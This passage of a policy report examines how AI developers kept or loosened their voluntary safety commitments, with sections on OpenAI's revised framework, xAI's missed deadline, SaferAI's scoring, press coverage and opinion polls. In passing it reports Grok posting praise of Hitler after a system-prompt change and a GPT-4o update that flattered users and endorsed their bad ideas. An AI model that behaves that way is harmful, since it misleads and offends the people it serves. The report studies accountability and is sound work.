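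The last of OpenAI's improvements, automated tests for every model the framework covers, is more debatable. Slower studies with human experts follow if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. Automation makes it easier to test every model, but also to release one without asking an expert. OpenAI argued that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep pace. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing. Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for preparedness at OpenAI, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

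In both versions, OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, and the board may reverse them.

### Steven Adler's objection about fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose. A malicious user who fine-tunes a model on dangerous material may make it better at a harmful task than the released version. OpenAI therefore promised in 2023 to fine-tune its models for each kind of misuse and test those versions without safeguards.

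Before the revision, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, praised this promise in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He wrote that no other company had promised as much, but that there was limited evidence OpenAI was keeping the promise.

In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to test its models with their most capable settings and the best supporting software, and to use a version that hardly ever refuses. Fine-tuning appears only as an example of what OpenAI would do if it planned to release a model's weights, which would let anyone retrain it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

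The text supports him on both points. The promise is narrower, and OpenAI's list of changes says the new passage gives "more detail" on its testing without mentioning what was removed. His complaint was also milder than the quotation suggests. In the longer version in *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025), he accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests are necessary. He also thought it better for OpenAI to withdraw a promise than to leave it in place and not follow it, and he asked the company to be clearer that it had withdrawn this one.

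OpenAI could defend the narrower promise by arguing that most people can use its models only through its own service, where they cannot retrain them freely. Its new text ties the testing to the access attackers are likely to have. This argument weakens if OpenAI sells fine-tuning to customers, and OpenAI does treat "enabling finetuning" as a change that may bring a model back under the framework. The argument fails if someone steals the weights.

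OpenAI loosened its promise of outside audits in a similar way. In 2023 it said independent auditors would check its test results at intervals it would decide. It now offers outside testing when it thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. The forum reviewer claimed that OpenAI had ignored its promises on both audits and fine-tuned versions, and called the new wording on outside review weaker but more honest. If this is correct, OpenAI did no less testing after April 2025 than before, but outsiders lost their grounds for accusing it of failing to test.

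The changes OpenAI did not explain are the hardest part of the revision to reconcile with the Seoul text. OpenAI published its reasons for dropping persuasion and the lower risk levels, which met the text's condition for changing its approach. It published new wording on fine-tuned tests and audits without explaining why it dropped the old wording.

### Max Tegmark's objection and the clause on rivals

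The clause that drew the strongest language applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. Its reasoning is that a dangerous model on the open market would raise the risk for everyone, and that OpenAI's own safeguards could then do less to reduce it. The clause has four conditions. OpenAI must:

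- rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support this claim.

Goldman and Kahn summarised the clause as a willingness to release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but the summary omits all four conditions and the requirement that the rival's safeguards be worse.

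Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told the same reporters that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" and accused the companies of openly racing to build artificial general intelligence that nobody could control. The clause supports a narrower version of this objection. It ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of its least careful competitor, so the condition meant to prevent a race to the bottom only slows one. If that competitor has no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. A third company with a similar clause could then measure itself against either of them. OpenAI is also the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

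However, the clause did not by itself lower any safeguard. The first version had no rule for this situation, and OpenAI could always have responded to a rival by rewriting the framework, as it did in April 2025. For this reason the forum reviewer welcomed the clause, despite doubting that OpenAI would keep its safeguards above a rival's. A company is easier to criticise for reducing safeguards if it has promised to announce the reduction. Tegmark's larger claim is about the whole industry's aims, so the wording of one company's framework cannot prove or disprove it.

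A less noticed passage deserves more of the criticism. It tells OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", including dangerous models that other companies have released, when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the four conditions applies to that judgement, so OpenAI could decide that a rival's model had made weaker safeguards sufficient and have no duty under this passage to tell the public.

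### Who published by the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, according to METR, 12 of the 20 had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR listed no framework for the other eight: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Because this count came ten months after the deadline, more than eight companies may have missed it.

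MiniMax and 01.AI have the best excuse for being late, since they signed only days before the summit. The other six signed in Seoul and had almost nine months to prepare their frameworks. One of them, Mistral AI, is from France, which hosted the summit.

SaferAI's count is slightly different. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) names six signatories that failed to publish a framework as promised, and these do not include IBM or Samsung. The two groups may disagree on which of the companies' many documents about responsible AI count as a framework. The Midas Project's tracker had also found in February 2025 that AI companies fell short.

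Some companies had little left to do to meet the deadline. OpenAI had published its first framework five months before it signed, and METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, already covered three. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed, so a list of late companies leaves them out even though they promised less than the signatories.

A company can also publish a framework that lacks what the Seoul text asks for. The text's most demanding commitment is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks remain too high. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had both, so fewer than a third of the signatories had covered the full commitment by December 2025.

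Cohere's framework contains neither kind of condition. It deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere said that research on risks such as AI systems copying themselves was not mature enough. That view of the evidence is defensible, but the company had already signed a promise to plan for severe risks.

### xAI's draft and its missed deadline

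xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for a revised version. It missed that deadline and released Grok 4 in July with only the draft in place. The fuller framework came on 20 August, 102 days late.

Whether xAI also missed the Seoul deadline depends on whether a draft counts. The Seoul text calls for companies to publish a framework and does not mention drafts, so xAI could say that it complied. But by promising a revised version within three months, xAI admitted that the first one was not finished. The missed May deadline is simpler because xAI set it voluntarily.

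The final version was stricter than the draft in some respects, but according to Stelling and colleagues, xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds before publishing the framework in August. Grok 4, which xAI had released six weeks earlier, exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

This sequence looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. Companies publish drafts so they can revise them, and xAI may have decided that the tests measured danger poorly. The Seoul condition that companies explain such changes mattered more here than in most cases.

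METR nevertheless counts xAI among the nine companies whose frameworks have capability thresholds, and notes that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. Both findings can be true, because a company can set numerical targets for a model's behaviour, such as how often it refuses, without saying which abilities would make it too dangerous. METR also quotes xAI's description of the "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize", in which the word "may" leaves xAI free not to use the thresholds.

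Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its draft framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Outsiders could identify this breach because the promise was specific and the release date was known.

### How SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks

Most promises in the published frameworks are harder to check. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process.

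Each framework received a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 meant the company did not mention the subject, and 100% meant it met the highest possible standard. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups of criteria, and another did it for governance. Two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team published the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so a company can dispute a particular judgement.

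| Company | Overall score | Strongest group | Weakest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance (49%) | Analysing risks (21%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | Treating risks (38%) | Analysing risks (28%) |
| G42 | 24% | Governance (38%) | Identifying risks (17%) |
| Meta | 21% | Analysing risks (27%) | Governance (15%) |
| Google | 20% | Treating risks (27%) | Governance (12%) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Treating risks (28%) | Identifying risks (7%) |
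| Amazon | 18% | Treating risks (23%) | Identifying risks (11%) |
| xAI | 16% | Identifying risks (22%) | Treating risks (5%) |
| Nvidia | 16% | Governance (23%) | Analysing risks (11%) |
| Magic | 11% | Analysing risks (14%) | Treating risks (8%) |
| Naver | 10% | Governance (18%) | Identifying and analysing risks (both 7%) |
| Cohere | 8% | Treating risks (12%) | Analysing risks (5%) |

The median score was 18%. The scores are low partly because the team chose an aspirational standard that mature industries took decades to reach. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion. This is a fairer target, since each promise in it has already been accepted by at least one AI company.

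The ranking depends on what the researchers measured. Meta narrowly beat Google because its framework has firmer wording and details how its models might enable a catastrophe. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google 20% and Meta 5% because it also considered evidence such as safety research and model cards. Meta's report on Llama 4 gave no results for its tests on chemical and biological weapons, which shows how far a company's practice can fall behind its framework. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third, so that score warrants some caution.

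OpenAI loosened its framework but still ranked second. It scored highest on identifying risks, partly because it had divided autonomy into several separate dangers. No company scored above 10% on having a process for discovering new kinds of risk. OpenAI had promised such a process in the first version of its framework, in a section on "unknown unknowns" that it removed in 2025. The forum reviewer welcomed the removal, saying that the section had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

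Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores to promises that left the company a choice. Most companies describe their most important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". It is often unclear who makes the final decision. Google's framework, for example, contains the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary". All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many promise to develop safeguards later without saying what these will be.

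As a result, the researchers say, outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A company that promises to pause "as appropriate" and then does not pause can say that a pause was not appropriate. A company with a vague framework may therefore appear to have a better record than one that made specific promises and broke some. Critics could point out that OpenAI had dropped its tests of fine-tuned models only because it had once explicitly promised them.

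Few companies have anyone independent on staff to make that judgement. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Anthropic was the only company to describe such a role in detail.

Stelling and colleagues also concluded that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes with its reasons. A new version number does not show which of the two has happened. Anthropic had reached version 2.2 of its policy by May 2025 and replaced it with a third version in February 2026, while Google had reached version 3.0 by the end of 2025. Even a published list can leave out retreats, as OpenAI's list of twelve changes did.

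## What the press reported

A lapse can damage a company's reputation only if people outside the field hear about it. Four episodes from 2025 show how widely the press reported such lapses: Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework, the 10 May deadline that xAI missed, and an open letter in which UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Technology and business outlets covered all four, usually within days. A search found only two general-audience outlets that reported any of them, TIME and the broadcaster Euronews, and each covered one episode.

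The sample comes from web searches on each episode. Articles count if the outlet's own staff wrote them, and those that mainly summarised someone else's reporting are listed separately. Copies on other sites count only for the original publisher. For the letter, additional searches naming the Guardian, the BBC, the Telegraph and Politico found no story from any of them. Finding no story doesn't prove that an outlet published none, because search engines miss some articles, paywalls hide others, and radio and television items often leave no text to find.

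### Where the stories came from

Reporters found the Gemini story themselves. Transformer published the earliest article in the sample in late March. Its writer had asked Google DeepMind for comment but had received no reply by publication. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) followed on 3 April. Nolan and Kahn received Google's first reply on 2 April and published their article a week later, when the safety report still had not appeared.

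Campaigners publicised Google's failure to tell Fortune, for an April article, whether government testers had received the model. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), which advertised a demonstration in London on 30 June, PauseAI told supporters that Google had "refused to answer" Fortune. PauseAI cited the article again in the background paper for the parliamentarians' letter. Google gave TIME an answer in August, after the protest and the letter and almost five months after the Fortune article.

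OpenAI announced its revision itself. TechCrunch's article of the same day, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), led with the clause on rivals, as did Euronews's *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* three days later. Goldman and Kahn, writing for Fortune, led with the end of testing for persuasion. OpenAI had not pointed out its narrower promise about fine-tuned models, and both Fortune and Euronews relied on posts by Steven Adler to report it.

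xAI let the deadline pass without comment on its official channels, according to *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, a TechCrunch article (Wiggers, 2025). The missed deadline might have gone unnoticed if a watchdog, The Midas Project, had not pointed it out in a blog post on 13 May, the day the article appeared. The article repeated the post's criticisms that xAI's February draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development" and did not explain how xAI would choose and apply its safeguards. The Midas Project had already criticised xAI in a February press release, carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy, but as one of many companies that had not fully kept the Seoul promise.

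PauseAI UK created the fourth story. Its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask them to sign the letter, according to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), and the group gave it exclusively to TIME before publishing it on 29 August. Fortune covered the letter the same day in Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). The following Monday, the regulatory news service MLex circulated a summary with the letter attached, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025).

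The campaigners' choice of target also shaped the coverage. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too but had focused on Google because DeepMind's London headquarters was nearby. The amount written about Google is therefore a poor guide to whether it behaved worse than xAI.

### Which outlets covered each episode

Trade sites added to the coverage, often by repeating what others had found. On Dataconomy, a technology news site, Gülen's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) covered Google's April model card, and a month later Çelebi's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025) followed TechCrunch's xAI story. Techstrong's *Lacking AI safety net some powerful models come with trust issues* covered both the missing OpenAI and Google reports and took OpenAI's explanation from TechCrunch. Two small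 sites retold the story of the letter, Howays in *60 UK MPs Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledges* (2025) and Telecomlive in *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety pledge in UK*.

| Episode | Technology press | Business and policy press | General audience | Summaries of others' reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro report | Transformer (late March), TechCrunch (3 April), Dataconomy (18 April) | Fortune (9 April), Fortune (17 April) | None found | Techstrong (late April) |
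| OpenAI's revision | TechCrunch (15 April), The Decoder (April) | Axios (April), Fortune (16 April) | Euronews (18 April) | None found |
| xAI's missed deadline | TechCrunch (13 May) | None found | None found | Dataconomy (14 May) |
| Parliamentarians' letter | None found | Fortune (29 August), MLex (1 September) | TIME (29 August) | Howays, Telecomlive |

Fortune and TechCrunch each covered three of the four episodes. At Fortune, Beatrice Nolan wrote or co-wrote both Gemini articles, the article on the letter, and a July article on Grok 4, while Jeremy Kahn co-wrote three articles within nine days in April. Much of the coverage thus depended on a few reporters who wrote about the subject repeatedly.

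The Islington Tribune, a local general newspaper, covered the June protest on 4 July. In *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, Loubser reported that protesters had staged a mock trial outside Google's offices. She opened with their warning that AI could wipe everybody out. She gave the broken Seoul promises two sentences and did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though PauseAI had called the protest because that model's report was late.

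In February 2026, PauseAI UK and another group held a march about the dangers of AI in general, with around 300 people walking past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. The Independent and The Wall Street Journal covered it, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by PauseAI UK's organiser. This suggests that national newspapers were willing to cover campaigners against AI but were harder to interest in a late document.

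### Broken promises and a race to the bottom

Most of the Gemini coverage focused on broken promises. Transformer put the accusation in its headline, while Fortune wrote more cautiously of an "apparent violation". Neither mentioned that the White House text sets no deadline, so readers could easily have concluded that Google had missed a launch-day deadline. Fortune printed Google's denial in its follow-up on 17 April.

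Competition was the usual explanation. TechCrunch attributed OpenAI's revision to pressure to release models quickly. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology described a "race to the bottom" when discussing Gemini, as did Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, when discussing the clause on rivals. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" in publicity for the letter. Others compared AI safety with vehicle safety. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune in April that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. In August the Bishop of Oxford asked TIME's readers to imagine a car maker inviting the public to experiment with its brakes.

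Press coverage of xAI was more personal. Wiggers and Nolan, in her July article, both contrasted the company's lapses with Elon Musk's warnings about AI, and Fortune's headline included his description of AI as more "dangerous than nukes". The contrast is fair, since Musk had campaigned for stricter regulation, but it shifted attention from the company's documents to whether its owner was consistent.

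Coverage of OpenAI's revision was the most balanced. Goldman and Kahn reported that experts were split and that several had praised OpenAI for clearer risk categories and more attention to new threats, such as models that copy themselves. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, was neutral about the decision on persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who had founded an organisation to fight AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. The Decoder described the changes neutrally.

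The press quoted only a few people. Fortune quoted Bankston in both of its Gemini articles, and the article on OpenAI quoted two others connected with the same think tank, Miranda Bogen and Courtney Radsch, so the three did not give independent judgements. Fortune and Euronews both quoted Adler, who also appeared in a later WIRED article as co-founder of a non-profit that had helped write a letter about xAI's safety record. The Midas Project signed that letter too. This overlap has an innocent explanation, since few people read safety frameworks closely enough to comment on a new version within a day, and most who care about the subject already believe that companies should do more.

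From the first weeks, reporters presented the lapses as an argument for legislation. Bankston said it would be up to lawmakers to set transparency rules that companies could not avoid. Bogen said voluntary commitments "only go so far", and Miller told TIME that they were not working. Transformer itself called for regulation.

Follow-up articles were less common. Fortune returned to Gemini when the model card appeared, and its article also covered Meta's thin report, the missing GPT-4.1 report and OpenAI's revision. The sample contains no later news article devoted to OpenAI's revision. In the autumn, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, published by The Information, that the company had violated its recently published policy. He opened with California's SB 53, which the governor had signed that Monday. The law will require the largest developers to follow their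 own policies, which gave an editor a new reason to run a story about an old kind of lapse.

### Errors in the coverage

The Seoul summit took place in May 2024. TIME dated it to February 2024, and Fortune made the same mistake on the same day, although it had given the right month in April and July. The letter gives only the year. TIME and Fortune also described the summit in nearly the same words, as co-hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. Fortune may have followed TIME, or both may have used the same background material. Telecomlive repeated the February date.

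The xAI coverage contains a similar error. Wiggers wrote that xAI had published its draft at the Seoul summit in February, but the February summit was in Paris, nine months after Seoul. Çelebi repeated this a day later. Model Republic's newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* later described xAI's August framework as six months past its "self-imposed" Seoul deadline. It confused the Paris deadline, which all the signatories shared, with the May deadline xAI had set for itself.

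Accounts differed on when Google accepted the G7 code. Nolan and Kahn implied October 2023, Bankston said 2024 in the same article, and PauseAI wrote that Google had signed in 2025. There was no list of signatories, so reporters had no simple way to check the date.

Howays called the letter's signatories "60 UK MPs", but only 14 of the 63 people who have now signed it are MPs. The others are 20 peers, two bishops and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Telecomlive's headline gave the number as more than 60, but the article below it said "over half a dozen" lawmakers.

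The coverage was right about which documents were missing or late, so these mistakes do not weaken the main accusations. But the repeated errors show that some reporters borrowed from other articles, so two outlets sometimes amount to one source. They also suggest that even the people writing about the commitments were unfamiliar with them.

Euronews reported that OpenAI sorts risks into low, medium, high and critical, although OpenAI had just abolished the first two levels. Goldman and Kahn's account of the old limit on risky models exaggerated how much that limit had changed. Both errors would have made it hard for readers to judge how much OpenAI had loosened its framework.

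### Grok's antisemitic posts and its missing report

In July 2025, the same week xAI released Grok 4, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". The posts followed a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, the new prompt included an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

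xAI responded quickly. By 17 July it had apologised for what it called "horrific behavior", found related faults in Grok 4, changed the model's instructions and published the details on GitHub, a site where developers share code. On the missing safety report it gave Fortune no answer at all. If xAI had run the tests, as its adviser said, it could at least have told reporters when it would publish the results.

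The difference in coverage is harder to measure because the sample does not count articles about the antisemitic posts. Only one article in the sample, published by Fortune on 17 July, is mainly about the missing Grok 4 report. TIME mentioned the report in one sentence six weeks later. Nolan wrote in the Fortune article that the posts had "made headlines", and she used them to show why safety reports matter, so some readers learned of the missing report through the scandal about the posts. The Center for AI Safety's round-up of industry news covered the posts first and then Grok 4's benchmark scores, but did not mention the missing report. The center's director advises xAI, which might explain the omission, but the newsletter also appeared within days of the launch, when xAI might still have published a report.

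### OpenAI's revision and the flattering chatbot

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, ten days after it published its new Preparedness Framework. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and approve of their bad ideas. Users shared examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The sample again has no count of articles about the update, so only the speed of OpenAI's response can be compared. OpenAI corrected the chatbot in three days. It did not answer Euronews's question about the missing GPT-4.1 report in time for publication, and it made no similar reversal in the days after Adler complained that it had quietly dropped a promise.

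The contrast between the two OpenAI cases is weaker than it looks. ChatGPT's flattery was unintended, and OpenAI solved the problem by restoring the previous version. The framework revision was deliberate, so critics were asking the company to change its mind. Companies usually fix mistakes faster than they reverse decisions, regardless of press coverage. The same caution applies to xAI, which could edit a model's instructions much faster than it could write a full report.

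### Why the faulty chatbots drew a faster response

There are three possible explanations: more people used the products, the stories were simpler, and people could see who had been hurt. The number of users fits least well. OpenAI's framework and its flattering update affected the same ChatGPT users, yet OpenAI reacted within days only to the update. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to hundreds of millions of people, but the sample contains no national newspaper article about the late report. Grok's audience did differ in one way, because its posts appeared publicly on X, where people who had never used the chatbot could read them.

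Simplicity does not explain the coverage of the four episodes either. xAI's story was the simplest: the company named a date and missed it. It drew one original article and one summary. OpenAI's revision was the most complicated story, and a broadcaster covered it. OpenAI's fame probably explains more of this difference than the difficulty of the subject does.

Visible victims better explain the reaction to Grok. Its posts insulted an identifiable group of people, whereas nobody could identify a person harmed by a missing report. But the flattering update had no obvious victim at first, and OpenAI still withdrew it. Victims also don't guarantee a fast response. Wiggers mentioned in May 2025 that Grok would undress photographs of women on request, but French police did not search the Paris offices of X until February 2026, in an investigation that included illegal images, according to Branch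 (2026) in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*. The French authorities also had a law to enforce, whereas safety reports were voluntary.

Anyone could see the faults in the two chatbots. A user could post a screenshot of a reply that praised Hitler or a foolish business plan, and a reporter could print it. A missing report leaves nothing to screenshot, and its importance depends on whether it would have revealed a danger. This explanation fits both comparisons, but they were chosen for their contrast and cannot establish it. A better test would count the articles on every fault and every late document at several companies over a year, using the same search for each.

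## What surveys show about public awareness and concern

Press coverage of the lapses seldom reached general readers, so most people may never have heard of them. A web search found no polls from 2024 to 2026 that asked about safety frameworks, system cards or model cards. The polls it did find cover AI in general, support for rules, and trust in companies. Pollsters may still have asked about these documents or the lapses, because the search did not look separately for polls about the Google and OpenAI lapses and left out YouGov's regular opinion trackers.

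### How much people had heard

Pollsters usually measure awareness of AI as a whole, which is high. In June 2025, 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). In a Gallup survey of 3,152 adults a year later, 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025. Neither figure shows how many people know that safety reports exist.

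Awareness of particular uses of AI varies much more. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. Of these, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 61% of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses whether people qualify for welfare benefits. That use can affect a household's income, but the press covers it much less. If awareness depends more on press coverage than on importance, few people are likely to know about a late safety report.

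The closest measure of public awareness of a single company's conduct comes from February 2026, when Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to loosen limits on military uses of its model, Claude. Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults on 25 February for ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, and 56% said they had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute. Two days later the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, so awareness probably rose after the poll. Probably far fewer people had heard of OpenAI's revised framework, though nobody has measured this.

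In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. In the results, reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

### Support for testing and publication

Verasight found that 89% of the same respondents supported a rule that would make developers "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their strongest systems, including 55% who supported it strongly. The rule is close to the White House commitment on public reporting, but it would be compulsory. Support for independent review before release was just as high, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

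Verasight's question does not mention any trade-off, but a 2025 Gallup survey asked people to weigh AI safety and data security rules against faster AI development. Gallup conducted it for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% wanted the government to maintain these rules even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred speed. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

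In Gallup's follow-up questions, 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to do it. Only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules. The Seoul commitments rely largely on company testing and company-written rules, the two least popular options, since each company writes its own framework and decides how far to involve outsiders. Many people who want AI safety rules might therefore have been unimpressed by the voluntary promises even if every company had kept them.

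British results are similar. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 UK adults, and 89% agreed that AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe", even if this slowed things down. Support for mandatory safety testing was 82%, according to *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an opinion article in which one of the institute's directors argues for binding regulation. In the institute's 2024 survey, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. More than three quarters thought it very important for the government or regulators to have certain powers over AI, including access to developers' safety information. The 2024 survey deserves more weight than most online polls because its sample came from a randomly recruited panel and 62% of those invited took part.

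Campaign groups commissioned several other polls, with questions that suited their proposals. ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, worked with YouGov in Britain and found 71% support for a licensing regime (*2025 Poll Results*, 2025). The American advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults in September 2025. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) found that 63% believed AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, but the question gave the examples of "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users".

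The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for AI safety rules, also gives respondents context. In one June 2026 question, it explained that government experts were testing advanced models before release, listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks among the risks, and then described what supporters say (AI Policy Institute, 2026). However, its headline result is lower than Verasight's. In *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The comparison is loose because the two polls asked about different rules, but the AI Policy Institute offered respondents an alternative and Verasight did not, a difference in wording that is more useful to know than who paid for the poll.

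### Trust in the companies

If the lapses damaged the industry's reputation, trust in AI companies should have fallen in 2025. The level of trust in any one poll is weak evidence of this, because it depends on which companies the pollster names and what it asks people to trust them with. Fathom (2025), a policy group, found that half of Americans trusted tech companies on AI governance, but a Gallup and Bentley University poll found that fewer than a third trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that most lacked confidence in American companies.

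| Pollster | Country, date and sample | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US, 5–12 May 2025, 3,007 adults | Businesses using AI responsibly | 31% trusted them a lot or some |
| Fathom | US, 2025 | Tech companies governing AI | 50% trusted them |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, in Parker | UK, late 2025, 1,928 adults | Large technology companies, including social media, acting in the public interest | 51% did not trust them |
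| Pew Research Center | US, 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | US companies developing and using AI responsibly | 59% had little or no confidence |
| Verasight | US, 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 adults | Whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe | 30% the government, 14% Anthropic, 56% no opinion |

Pew's figure is the most useful for tracking change because Pew had asked the same question in 2024, before most of the lapses. The share with little or no confidence was also 59% that year. Between the two surveys, however, distrust fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The lapses are very unlikely to have made Republicans more trusting, and the change of president is a likelier cause of both shifts. Pew found a similar partisan split on the government's ability to regulate AI.

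Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025, weeks after Google published its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI loosened its framework. But "businesses" includes banks, shops and hospitals that use AI, so respondents may not have been thinking of developers. Two surveys so far apart also can't isolate the effect of a single event between them. At most, these trends can rule out a large and lasting fall in trust, which would not be expected if few people had heard the news.

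### One rule, two questions

Much of the gap between 89% support for publishing safety tests and the public's silence about missing ones comes from how survey questions are worded. In its 2024 survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute instead asked people what concerned them about large language models such as ChatGPT and let them choose any number of items from a list.

| Concern about large language models | Share choosing it |
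|---|---|
| Users losing problem-solving or critical thinking skills | 66% |
| Bias from the training data | 50% |
| Offensive or harmful content | 47% |
| Not knowing who is responsible for a mistake | 46% |
| Something else, in the respondent's own words | 5% |

The survey's list of worries did not include untested models or unpublished tests, so anyone worried about those had to choose "something else" and write it in. At most 5% of people raised either subject unprompted, and the true figure is probably much lower, because the 5% also includes every other worry missing from the list.

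Neither 89% nor 5% is the real level of concern. The polls come from different countries and years, but that cannot explain a gap of more than 80 points. Verasight's question named a rule, described it favourably and mentioned no drawbacks. The only four answers it published, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%, so people with no view apparently could not say so. On other questions in the survey that did let people avoid taking a position, between a third and a little over half did so, which suggests that some of the 89% probably formed their opinion on the spot.

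The list understates concern because people mostly tick the options they are given, and few write in their own. An open question, asked before any mention of testing or reports, would be a fairer test.

A survey by Anthropic (2026), which has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI, also suggests that people think first of harm they can picture. Among nearly 52,000 Americans surveyed in November and December 2025, the most common fears were job losses (64%), dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). Safety reports are only indirectly related to these fears.

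Adding one answer option can also change poll results substantially. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters would ban data centres in their area, but only 38% would when the poll offered safety standards as an alternative.

### Why broad support can go with silence

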